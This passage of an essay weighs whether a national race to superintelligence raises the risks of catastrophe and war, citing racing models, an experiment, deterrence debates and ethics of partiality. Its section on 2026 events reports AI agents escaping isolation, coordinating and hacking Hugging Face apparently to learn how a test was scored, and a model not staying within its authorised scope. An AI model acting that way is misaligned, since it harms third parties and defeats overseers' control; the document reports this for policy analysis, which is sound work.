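If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With three teams it is 67 per cent, with four 75 per cent, and with five 80 per cent. The second team adds 50 percentage points to that chance, while the fifth adds only 5. A government that joins several others in a race may therefore add much less danger than the whole race creates.

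The result changes if every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the most capable team leads the next by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level more than Δ below *s*, so it could expect to get at most *s* − Δ. If it let the leader win, it could expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of hostility between teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* is Δ/*e* or less, so the leader chooses that level. If *e* is 1 and Δ is 0.2, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

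Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability. In that case weak teams gamble and strong teams are more careful. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Hostility and number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostility 1, two teams** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Hostility 1, five teams** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
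| **Hostility 0.5, two teams** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Hostility 0.5, five teams** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, disaster is least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands cannot tell that it is weak and needs to take risks to win, or that a rival is close behind. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other parameters. In the table, knowing everyone's is safer when hostility is 0.5. But if *μ* is 2, two fully hostile teams have a 33 per cent chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and a 42 per cent chance when each also knows the other's.

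Adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win in a larger field. With a hostility of 0.5 and a *μ* of 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

These percentages assume that a developer without rivals can make its AI perfectly safe and that cutting precautions always speeds up development, so none of them is a forecast. If even a patient developer might lose control, some of the danger would remain without a race. And if customers or generals wanted only systems they could control, cutting precautions might not help anyone win.

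### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in that model choose once and cannot react to each other, so its result about information may not mean that rivals should keep secrets. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and when the more advanced company gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the companies race, but if it is high, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself.

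In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from cheating. Knowing a rival's strength may encourage a gamble when each side chooses only once, but helps each side respond to the other's moves when they choose repeatedly. Governments can change course many times, so the repeated case is probably closer to their situation.

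*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, compares competition with monopoly in another model. Two companies advance a technology until they decide to stop for good, and every advance risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. They take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and sometimes further. Both may go on until disaster strikes if each notices only after a long delay that the other has stopped, and they certainly will if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

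Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 about whether Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would support a pause that he could be sure all his rivals would join. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers support the idea that competition keeps companies moving faster than they would like, though executives also have an interest in blaming rivals for their own companies' speed.

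### An experiment with a small race

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a game in pairs. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. But Unsafe choices increased the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

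The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. A player's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so, according to their fullest statistical models. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only some of the models.

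These patterns come from an exploratory analysis after the main predictions had failed, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. Every participant was in a race, so the study doesn't measure how much less risk people would take without a rival. Unlike in an AI race, an Unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk. Still, if the pattern is real, haste on one side leads the other to hurry too, and a government's decision to race could increase the danger in its rival's laboratories as well as its own.

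### What expert surveys measure

Many AI researchers take the danger seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty per cent of the researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

These answers provide little evidence about premise 2, because a power-seeking system might emerge without escaping control, and it might emerge whether or not countries raced. To measure the effect of racing, researchers would have to ask each expert how probable catastrophe is with a race and without one. Even the overall level of risk is very uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be "extremely confident" either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk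 or that it poses none.

### The events of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored.

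OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, also from August, dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until July 20, a week after the attack ended. Rendall and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

The victim was a company, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it identified them. This was a serious accident but far from a permanent loss of control. It shows that a leading developer can fail to contain its systems or to notice quickly that it has failed. The attack supports premise 2 only if a less hurried developer would have prevented it or caught it sooner, which is plausible but unproven.

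Anthropic provided more direct evidence of competitive pressure in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes more care when its lead is larger. The change weakened a promise, but it does not prove that Anthropic has since built a system it would otherwise have held back.

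Later that year both companies slowed some of their work despite the competition. In "Path to Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI described pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic wrote in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026) that the company had also shelved the planned October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

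These pauses count against the claim that competition forces developers to ignore danger, and they fit the prediction in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that companies will hold back when they see the risk as high. In September, Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow the development of capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of several rival companies voiced support. But the summer pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had already broken into another company, which would be too late for an accident that people could not recover from.

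### From companies to countries

Most of this evidence is about companies, while premise 2 is about governments. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and they would compete for customers, investors and staff even if China had no AI industry. If the American government stopped trying to beat China and did nothing else, much of the pressure on the two companies would remain.

Regulation is the main link between the race among nations and the race among companies. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. A government that isn't racing could make all its companies slow down together, so that none would fall behind the others by being careful. Evidence that companies cut corners under competition is therefore relevant to national policy only if a government that chose not to race would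 regulate its companies.

A national race could reduce some dangers. If a government merged its companies into a single project, like the Manhattan Project that the American commissioners recommended, fewer teams would compete, which is why Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers. But two national projects might be more hostile to each other than the companies had been. In the table above, going from five teams with a hostility of 0.5 to two with a hostility of 1 lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 50 per cent if nobody knows any team's capability, and leaves it at 67 per cent if everyone knows every team's capability. The model therefore doesn't imply that a race between nations is more dangerous than one between companies, although either is more dangerous than no race.

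Fudenberg and Koh think their models may also apply to competition between the United States and China. The companies in those models care only about losing their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that these companies would hold back more readily if they considered the harm to society. A government that puts its citizens' safety first should consider that harm, and so should be more cautious than a company. But officials may not be so careful in practice. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

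### How much danger racing adds

Racing probably adds some danger. It leaves less time and fewer resources for safety and increases secrecy, all of which raise the risk. Anthropic's change of policy also shows that a developer's willingness to pause can depend on its rivals. The main counterargument is that faster development also speeds up safety research. This would reduce the added danger, but would cancel it only if safety research sped up at least as much as everything else.

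The evidence does not support any particular figure for the risk. The percentages in the models follow from their assumptions. Katzke and Futerman use a 10 per cent chance of losing control in an example, but only for the sake of argument, and they take no position on the real likelihood.

The risk added by racing can't be greater than the total risk in a race. Someone who thinks an AI race has a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe can attribute at most one percentage point to racing. Someone who puts the total at 10 per cent and blames a quarter of it on racing would attribute 2.5 points. The risk added by a single government's decision to race would be smaller if its rivals would race anyway, and larger if its decision led them to join in. The added risk could be a fraction of a percentage point or several points, given what is known, so a government that relies on premise 2 should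 check whether its conclusion still holds at the low end.

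## Does racing make war more likely?

A race to superintelligence could get citizens killed even if nobody lost control of an AI system, because the race might lead the United States and China into war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree with one another about how likely this is. One contributor, Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes two conditions for such a war. The competition must first give leaders a motive for using force that they would otherwise lack. Deterrence must then fail, meaning that leaders decide to attack despite the risk of retaliation.

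### Why a rival might attack

Katzke and Futerman claim that the assumption that makes racing attractive also gives a rival a reason to launch a preventive attack, using force to weaken the racing state before it becomes too strong to resist.

Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that governments understand this. China has nuclear weapons, so an American system could be decisive only if it could stop China from retaliating with them. Chinese leaders who understood this would see an American project close to success as a threat to their state's survival. They would have to act before the system worked, because afterwards they could not resist. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, describes their choice as one between permanent subordination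 and military action. The likely targets would be data centres, chip factories and research facilities.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. First, China might not grasp what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against it. Second, the American government might hide its progress, but electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal a large project. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Third, Chinese leaders might think their chance of winning was good enough that an attack wasn't worth the risk. That would require a close race, in which the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.

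Better security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps pace with little effort and the American lead shrinks. If they can't, China has more reason to use force. The strictest security would also concentrate the project in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that both governments understand the stakes at the same time. An American government might race because it expects China to recognize the stakes later and hopes to finish first. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies do the pioneering work, then steal the results and put them to better use. Destroying the American projects would then hurt China too. But Americans have stated their hopes openly.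 Katzke and Futerman point out that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for "robust military superiority" leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Would a nuclear power take the risk?

An attack on the United States could end in nuclear war, and Katzke and Futerman concede that full-scale American retaliation would threaten China about as badly as an American superintelligence would. If Chinese leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, a strike makes sense only if it lowers the chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike would cut the chance of a decisive American advantage from 50 to 30 per cent. Chinese leaders would have reason to attack if the strike carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, but not if it carried a 25 per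 cent chance.

Leaders who doubted that superintelligence was coming, or that a strike would delay it for long, would see almost no benefit in attacking. Rendall and colleagues think such doubts are likely, since policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios for a preventive war and conclude that one is unlikely in absolute terms.

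Still, leaders have run such risks before. AI Frontiers notes that President Kennedy put the odds of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think a government might again risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman add that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike could be more tempting than a nuclear one, because leaders might expect to contain the war that followed.

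In a board game about the AI race, players take the parts of governments and other key actors. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the game's developers' finding that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying the most powerful AI. This is weak evidence, because players lose nothing if a war goes badly. A race also develops in most of these games, so we can learn little from them about how often players would fight without one.

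### If nuclear deterrents survive

James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks even a very capable AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so he rejects the assumption behind both racing and preventive attack. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AI that only made a country richer or its conventional forces stronger therefore wouldn't let it conquer a nuclear power.

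The AI would instead have to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or provide an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers and destroying them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, and the defender would add decoys. A perfect missile shield would face similar problems, and an enemy could get around it by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country.

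If Fearon is right, an American lead would not threaten China's survival, and China would have little reason to start a war over it. But his argument also implies that Americans wouldn't need to race to escape subjection. A supporter of racing therefore can't use Fearon's argument to dismiss the danger of a preventive attack while insisting that a Chinese lead would be fatal.

Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, leaders could still go to war over them. Mueller stresses that deterrence depends on what leaders believe about AI. If Chinese leaders wrongly believed that an American system could disarm them, they might attack to prevent it. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. He also accepts that countries might respond to a weakened deterrent by building new weapons or spreading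 them more widely, which would create other dangers.

### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

Some writers hope that the threat of attack could prevent a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Hendrycks et al. think such projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so a state that expected sabotage would have little to gain from trying.

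Under MAIM, states would threaten to respond to a rival's research, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to respond to an attack, which is usually easy to recognise. MAIM would therefore require rivals to agree roughly on how much progress is too much and to be able to see when someone has passed that point. They would also need the means to do enough damage.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted all of this in a 2025 commentary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three, restates their objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress probably wouldn't be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. The threat of attack therefore probably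 wouldn't stop either side from pressing ahead. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are similarly sceptical in a 2025 post, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

These objections apply more to large physical strikes than to secret cyberattacks, which need no bombers and may cost little. But a government that wanted to deter cyberattacks might have to threaten severe retaliation. Mueller expects that it would have to threaten something worse than damaging the attacker's AI industry in return. Sabotage would lead to war only if the victim identified the attacker, or thought it had, and then carried out its threat. Because cyberattacks are hard to trace, the victim might not retaliate, or might retaliate against the wrong country.

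*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry as a series of mathematical games. In these games, the two sides settle into sabotaging each other, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes their relations less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. The games can't be used to predict what real governments would do, but they show how mutual sabotage could persist without stopping the race.

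A government could instead make its AI industry harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends this to the United States, along with ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race driven by hopes of a lasting first-mover advantage would be dangerous for the United States, but they don't propose slowing AI down. Their approach could discourage attacks without requiring China's agreement. But Mueller notes in his earlier chapter that spare facilities and tighter security cost money and can slow the work they protect, so a government determined to finish first may neglect them.

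### Taiwan

A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to become a war. The race would have this effect only if leaders valued the chips enough to change their decision about whether to fight, which already depends on national feeling, alliances and the chances of winning.

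Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The more the two sides care about the stakes, the more dangerous the bidding becomes. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that Taiwan's factories would determine who got superintelligence first, both might accept a higher risk of nuclear war than they would over the island alone.

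A war over Taiwan would probably stop its chip factories, so a country that relies on those chips has a reason to keep the peace. Export controls that deny China the most advanced chips weaken that reason, because China would lose less if production stopped. Racing could therefore make war more likely by slowing China down, as well as by raising the value of winning.

AI could also change each side's chances in a war. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack if China had it first. But he expects AI to generally help the defender if both sides have it, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. A war might also begin for reasons unrelated to AI and then spread to data centres, which, as Mueller points out, either side might attack to weaken the other. The dispute over Taiwan would exist without an AI race, so supporters of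 restraint can blame racing for only part of the danger.

### Faster and more automated decisions

Miles Brundage, who worries more about racing than most of the other contributors, describes a "flash war" in which automated systems on two sides react to each other too quickly for people to step in. He compares it to the 2010 "flash crash" on the American stock market. One side's system might mistake a movement for an attack and respond, and the other side's system might then respond in turn. For this to start a major war, governments would have to let machines use force without human approval, or rely on their advice so heavily that approval meant little. The machines would also have to do serious damage before anyone could stop them.

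Rendall and colleagues worry most about nuclear weapons. Automated launch decisions might appeal to a weaker state that feared it would have no time to retaliate, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Enemies could also trick an AI system with misleading information. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule.

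Mueller sees strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But that evidence comes from wars that people decided to start, often after days or weeks of crisis, so it is less reassuring about machines that could act in seconds. In Fearon's account, commanders who suspect that an enemy has secretly broken into their computers may hesitate to start a complex attack because they doubt it will work.

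An army could automate its weapons with much less capable AI even if no country were trying to build superintelligence, and a government could race to superintelligence while keeping people in charge of every weapon. Racing encourages automation mainly by making delay seem risky. Brundage expects competition to weaken the caution that now slows armies' adoption of AI, though officials who have accepted shortcuts in a laboratory might still reject them in a missile force.

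### A balance of power nobody can count

Governments can count one another's missiles and planes, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two countries might therefore disagree about which is stronger, and each might expect to win a war. One might even enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems.

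Suppose countries A and B are quarrelling over something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If both think A has a 70 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. Any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than war. But if A's estimate stays the same and B puts its own chance at 60 per cent, B expects 50 from fighting. A wants at least 60 and B at least 50, so no division of the 100 satisfies both.

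Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster progress would shorten this period, and AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid wars that neither side wanted.

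Kreps's case depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and how much computing power each project uses. She also wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. The race that the American commissioners imagined would probably be fast but not open. Kreps therefore gives a reason to develop AGI quickly and openly, but not a reason to sacrifice precaution to beat China.

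Even open progress might be less calming than she hopes. Brundage points out that the superpowers took many years to develop the ideas and agreements that steadied the Cold War, while AI could change the situation within weeks or months. Openness also helps only if it reveals something reassuring. Chinese leaders who could see that an American project was about to succeed would be less likely to misjudge it, but they would have a clearer reason to attack.

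### The danger of nearly winning

A rival considering a preventive attack would care about the size of the leader's advantage, so a cautious country that pulled far ahead could look as threatening as a reckless one. Racing makes a large advantage more likely, and officials who describe the goal as global dominance make it harder for rivals to believe they have nothing to fear. But a country that stopped racing and remained far ahead could still face an attack.

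A large lead may protect a nation's citizens from an accident but expose them to war. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of competing teams, a leader can take more precautions when its lead is large. But a large lead would also frighten a rival most. In a close race, the rival has less reason to attack because it may still win, but neither side can easily slow down.

The danger of war might also continue after one nation wins the race. Burdette and Demelash judge that a nation is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The attacker would then be the winner of the race. If its advantage were decisive, it might have little to fear from retaliation, but if its leaders had overestimated their lead, their own citizens could suffer a nuclear response.

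No source gives a reliable figure for how much racing adds to the risk of war. Before launching a preventive attack, a rival would have to believe that the lead would be decisive, see that it was losing, expect a strike to work and accept the danger of escalation. If each condition had a 30 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of an attack would be about 0.8 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about 6 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly the risk grows when several conditions become more likely together, as they might near the end of a race. Early on, rivals have little reason to attack and are very unsure whether they need to. The added danger is probably greatest when one side seems close to winning and its rival still thinks an attack could prevent that.

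## Who bears the harm, and how to compare defeat with death

A war over AI would kill people in the racing countries first, and their cities would probably be targets if it turned nuclear. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, thinks that a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might also have killed most people in neutral countries. On milder assumptions, he expects that those countries would have had deaths from fallout, more cancer, and enough upheaval to produce authoritarian governments. Even so, people in neutral countries would be more likely to survive than people in the countries at war. War would therefore harm compatriots more than most foreigners, which is more than premise 3 requires.

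Losing control of a superintelligent system would probably endanger everyone about equally. The system could copy itself across borders and would have no reason to spare the country that built it. Rendall and colleagues explain that it could do great harm without being hostile, by using up resources that people need. Those resources are much the same everywhere.

Accidents, by contrast, do harm wherever a system runs or can reach. A failure in American hospital software would mostly hurt Americans. But an AI agent that escapes from a test in California can break into computers on any continent, and developers sell the same systems in many countries. If all the victims were abroad, a government that counted only its own citizens could ignore the harm, except for the risk of retaliation or lost trade. The claim that racing defeats partiality must therefore rest mainly on the larger disasters.

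The United States has about 340 million citizens, or about 4 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. If racing adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, it causes 82 million expected deaths worldwide, 3.4 million of them among Americans. The added risk would most likely kill nobody, but it raises the chance that all 340 million Americans die by one percentage point.

### How much risk partiality can justify

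Suppose racing brings a gain *G* to each citizen and nothing to foreigners, but imposes an expected loss *L* on every person in the world. An impartial government weighs the gains of 340 million citizens against the losses of 8.2 billion people, so it races only if *G* is more than about 24 times *L*. A government that counts only its citizens weighs those gains against the citizens' own losses, so it races whenever *G* is larger than *L*.

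Most governments are somewhere in between. One that gives each citizen *w* times the weight of a foreigner races if

340*wG* > 340*wL* + 7,860*L*,

where the last term is the loss to the 7.86 billion foreigners. Dividing both sides by 340*w* gives

*G* > *L*(1 + 23.1/*w*).

If citizens count ten times as much as foreigners, *G* must therefore be more than about 3.3 times *L*. The right-hand column of the table is for the case where foreigners, instead of gaining nothing, each gain half as much as each citizen, as might happen if racing led to new medicines.

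| Weight given to each citizen | Gain needed if foreigners gain nothing | Gain needed if foreigners gain half as much |
|---|---|---|
| **Same as a foreigner** | 24 × *L* | 1.9 × *L* |
| **10 times a foreigner** | 3.3 × *L* | 1.5 × *L* |
| **100 times a foreigner** | 1.2 × *L* | 1.1 × *L* |
| **Only citizens count** | 1 × *L* | 1 × *L* |

Partiality can make a government much more willing to put the world at risk. If foreigners gain nothing, a government that gives its citizens ten times the weight of foreigners will race for about a seventh of the gain an impartial government would require. But the gain it requires never falls below *L*, however heavily it weights its citizens. If racing harms citizens more than it benefits them, giving their interests more weight strengthens the case against racing.

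This limit depends on the citizens' own loss. If an accident would harm each citizen only a tenth as much as each foreigner, a government that counts only its citizens would race for any gain larger than that smaller loss, regardless of the harm abroad.

To use any of these formulas, a government must measure *G* and *L* on the same scale. That is hard because supporters of racing mostly want to protect citizens from subjection, while critics mostly fear that racing will kill them.

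### The Cold War dispute over disarmament

Philosophers made a similar comparison in the 1980s, when they debated whether the United States should keep its nuclear weapons. Douglas Lackey's "Missiles and Morals" (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 1982) compared the most likely nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides would fire, with the most likely one if the United States disarmed alone, in which only the Soviet Union would fire. According to his summary in *Immoral Risks* (1985), he estimated that the two-sided war would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties.

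If saving lives is the main aim, deterrence is then the better policy only if it makes a two-sided war less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack would be after disarmament. If disarmament carried a 15 per cent chance of an attack, for example, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 1 per cent. Lackey did not believe deterrence was that much safer, so he concluded that it was unjustified.

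Gregory Kavka and Russell Hardin criticised the argument, and Lackey answered them both in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). According to *The Ethics of the Bomb* in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, the usual objection to arguments like Lackey's is that all-out war is very unlikely under deterrence, while disarmament would make Soviet domination much more likely. The choice is between a small risk of a greater harm and a larger risk of a lesser one. Lackey's ratio cannot settle that choice because it counts only casualties. If the Soviet Union had used its weapons to dictate terms to a disarmed America without firing them, the ratio would have shown no loss.

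Kavka did count domination as a loss. *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (Kavka 1987) opens with the example of a nation that believes only the threat of retaliation can reliably prevent either a nuclear attack or a rival's use of nuclear blackmail to dominate the world. Many supporters of racing see a rival's superintelligence as a similar threat.

McMahan agreed with Lackey that disarming would be better than continuing with deterrence as it then was. But he said the argument would fail if nuclear war was already very unlikely, because disarmament could then reduce the risk of war only slightly, while still making domination much more likely. He therefore needed to show that deterrence was dangerous, and he judged that it had a significant chance of leading to nuclear war, perhaps within thirty years. Those years ended in 2016 without a nuclear war. He may still have been right, since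 a serious risk can pass without harm, but such arguments depend heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure well.

A government partial to its own citizens would have had a further reason to doubt Lackey's figure of fifteen, which counts casualties in every country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people, all of them American, and that a two-sided war would kill 150 million, half of them American. The war would kill fifteen times as many people as the attack, but only seven and a half times as many Americans. Partiality weakens the case for disarmament here because much of the added harm falls on the enemy's population. It would not weaken the case against risking extinction in the same way, because extinction would kill all of the government's own citizens.

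Restraint in AI is also a less drastic step than nuclear disarmament, because a country that slowed its AI projects would keep its nuclear weapons and could still retaliate. Those weapons might or might not be enough to prevent subjection by a superintelligent rival, but the country would not be defenceless from the start.

### Is subjection worse than death?

"Better dead than Red" was a Cold War slogan for people who would rather risk nuclear war than live under communism. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that similar reasoning might lead officials to gamble with AI. They write that if several powers did so, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

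The slogan can mean that certain death is better than subjection or, more weakly, that subjection is bad enough to justify some risk of death, which is much easier to accept. Suppose racing raises the chance that all citizens die by one percentage point and lowers the chance of subjection by ten. Racing is then better for them if subjection is more than a tenth as bad as death. If racing lowers the chance of subjection by only two points, subjection has to be more than half as bad as death.

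McMahan distinguishes several claims that someone using the slogan might be making. One is only that he personally would not find life under Soviet rule worth living, which is no basis for national policy. Another is that destruction would be better for his country as a whole. McMahan thinks even the second claim is too narrow because it leaves out foreigners and future generations. But a government that puts its own citizens first should ask about the effect on the country as a whole.

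McMahan argues that nuclear war would be worse for Americans than Soviet domination. Most people living under Soviet domination found their lives worth living, and he expects that most Americans would too. He also answers those who say that liberty matters more than life. Anyone who respects people's choices, he argues, should regard the war as worse, because it would kill people who preferred to live, while a person who preferred death to domination could still choose it.

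McMahan's argument treats liberty as each person getting the outcome he prefers. Someone who values self-government wants to live in a free country, and the option of dying doesn't give him that. On David Miller's view of the nation, subjection would take something from all its members that none of them could recover alone. McMahan's argument shows that liberty is a poor reason for preferring everyone's death, but not that subjection is a minor harm.

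He has a better argument about the survivors. He cites the historian Michael Howard, who expected any government that emerged in America after a nuclear war to be authoritarian. The war would thus destroy the freedom it was meant to protect. Likewise, people who survived a loss of control over AI would no longer govern themselves. Citizens could lose their liberty whether their government races or loses the race, so a government comparing the two has to count that danger on both sides.

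### Whether subjection could end

People can recover from subjection, though it may take generations, but they can't recover from extinction. In 1986 McMahan used dissidents in Poland as an example of life under Soviet domination. Three years later Polish voters defeated the communists in a partly free election, and an opposition-led government took office. Subjection that has a good chance of ending within a few decades is much less bad than subjection that lasts for ever.

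Superintelligence could make that chance smaller. Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that it would allow totalitarian rule to endure. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, because superintelligence could greatly increase a government's power to coerce and manipulate people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler who could replace them with obedient machines would have less to fear from a revolt. Polish history is therefore only weak evidence about how long subjection would last after an AI race.

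But if a nation won the race, its own rulers would have the same powers. So the fear of permanent tyranny supports racing only to the extent that a rival's victory is more likely to lead to it than the nation's own.

### Citizens who are not yet born

If subjection could last for centuries, it matters whether a government owes anything to future citizens. Counting them can make extinction look less bad, though one might expect it to look worse.

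Suppose subjection is a tenth as bad as death for each person. If a government counts only living citizens, extinction is ten times as bad as subjection. Now suppose subjection would last ten generations of equal size, including the present one, and the government also counts the interests of later generations. If it holds that it owes nobody a birth, it would count ten generations of subjection but only one generation of deaths, because extinction would prevent the other nine from existing. The two outcomes would then be equally bad. If it instead counted each unlived life as a loss as great as a death, extinction would again be ten times as bad.

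McMahan similarly thinks it is considerably more important for future generations to exist than for them to be free from Soviet domination. Many philosophers would disagree, because a person who never exists can't be deprived of anything.

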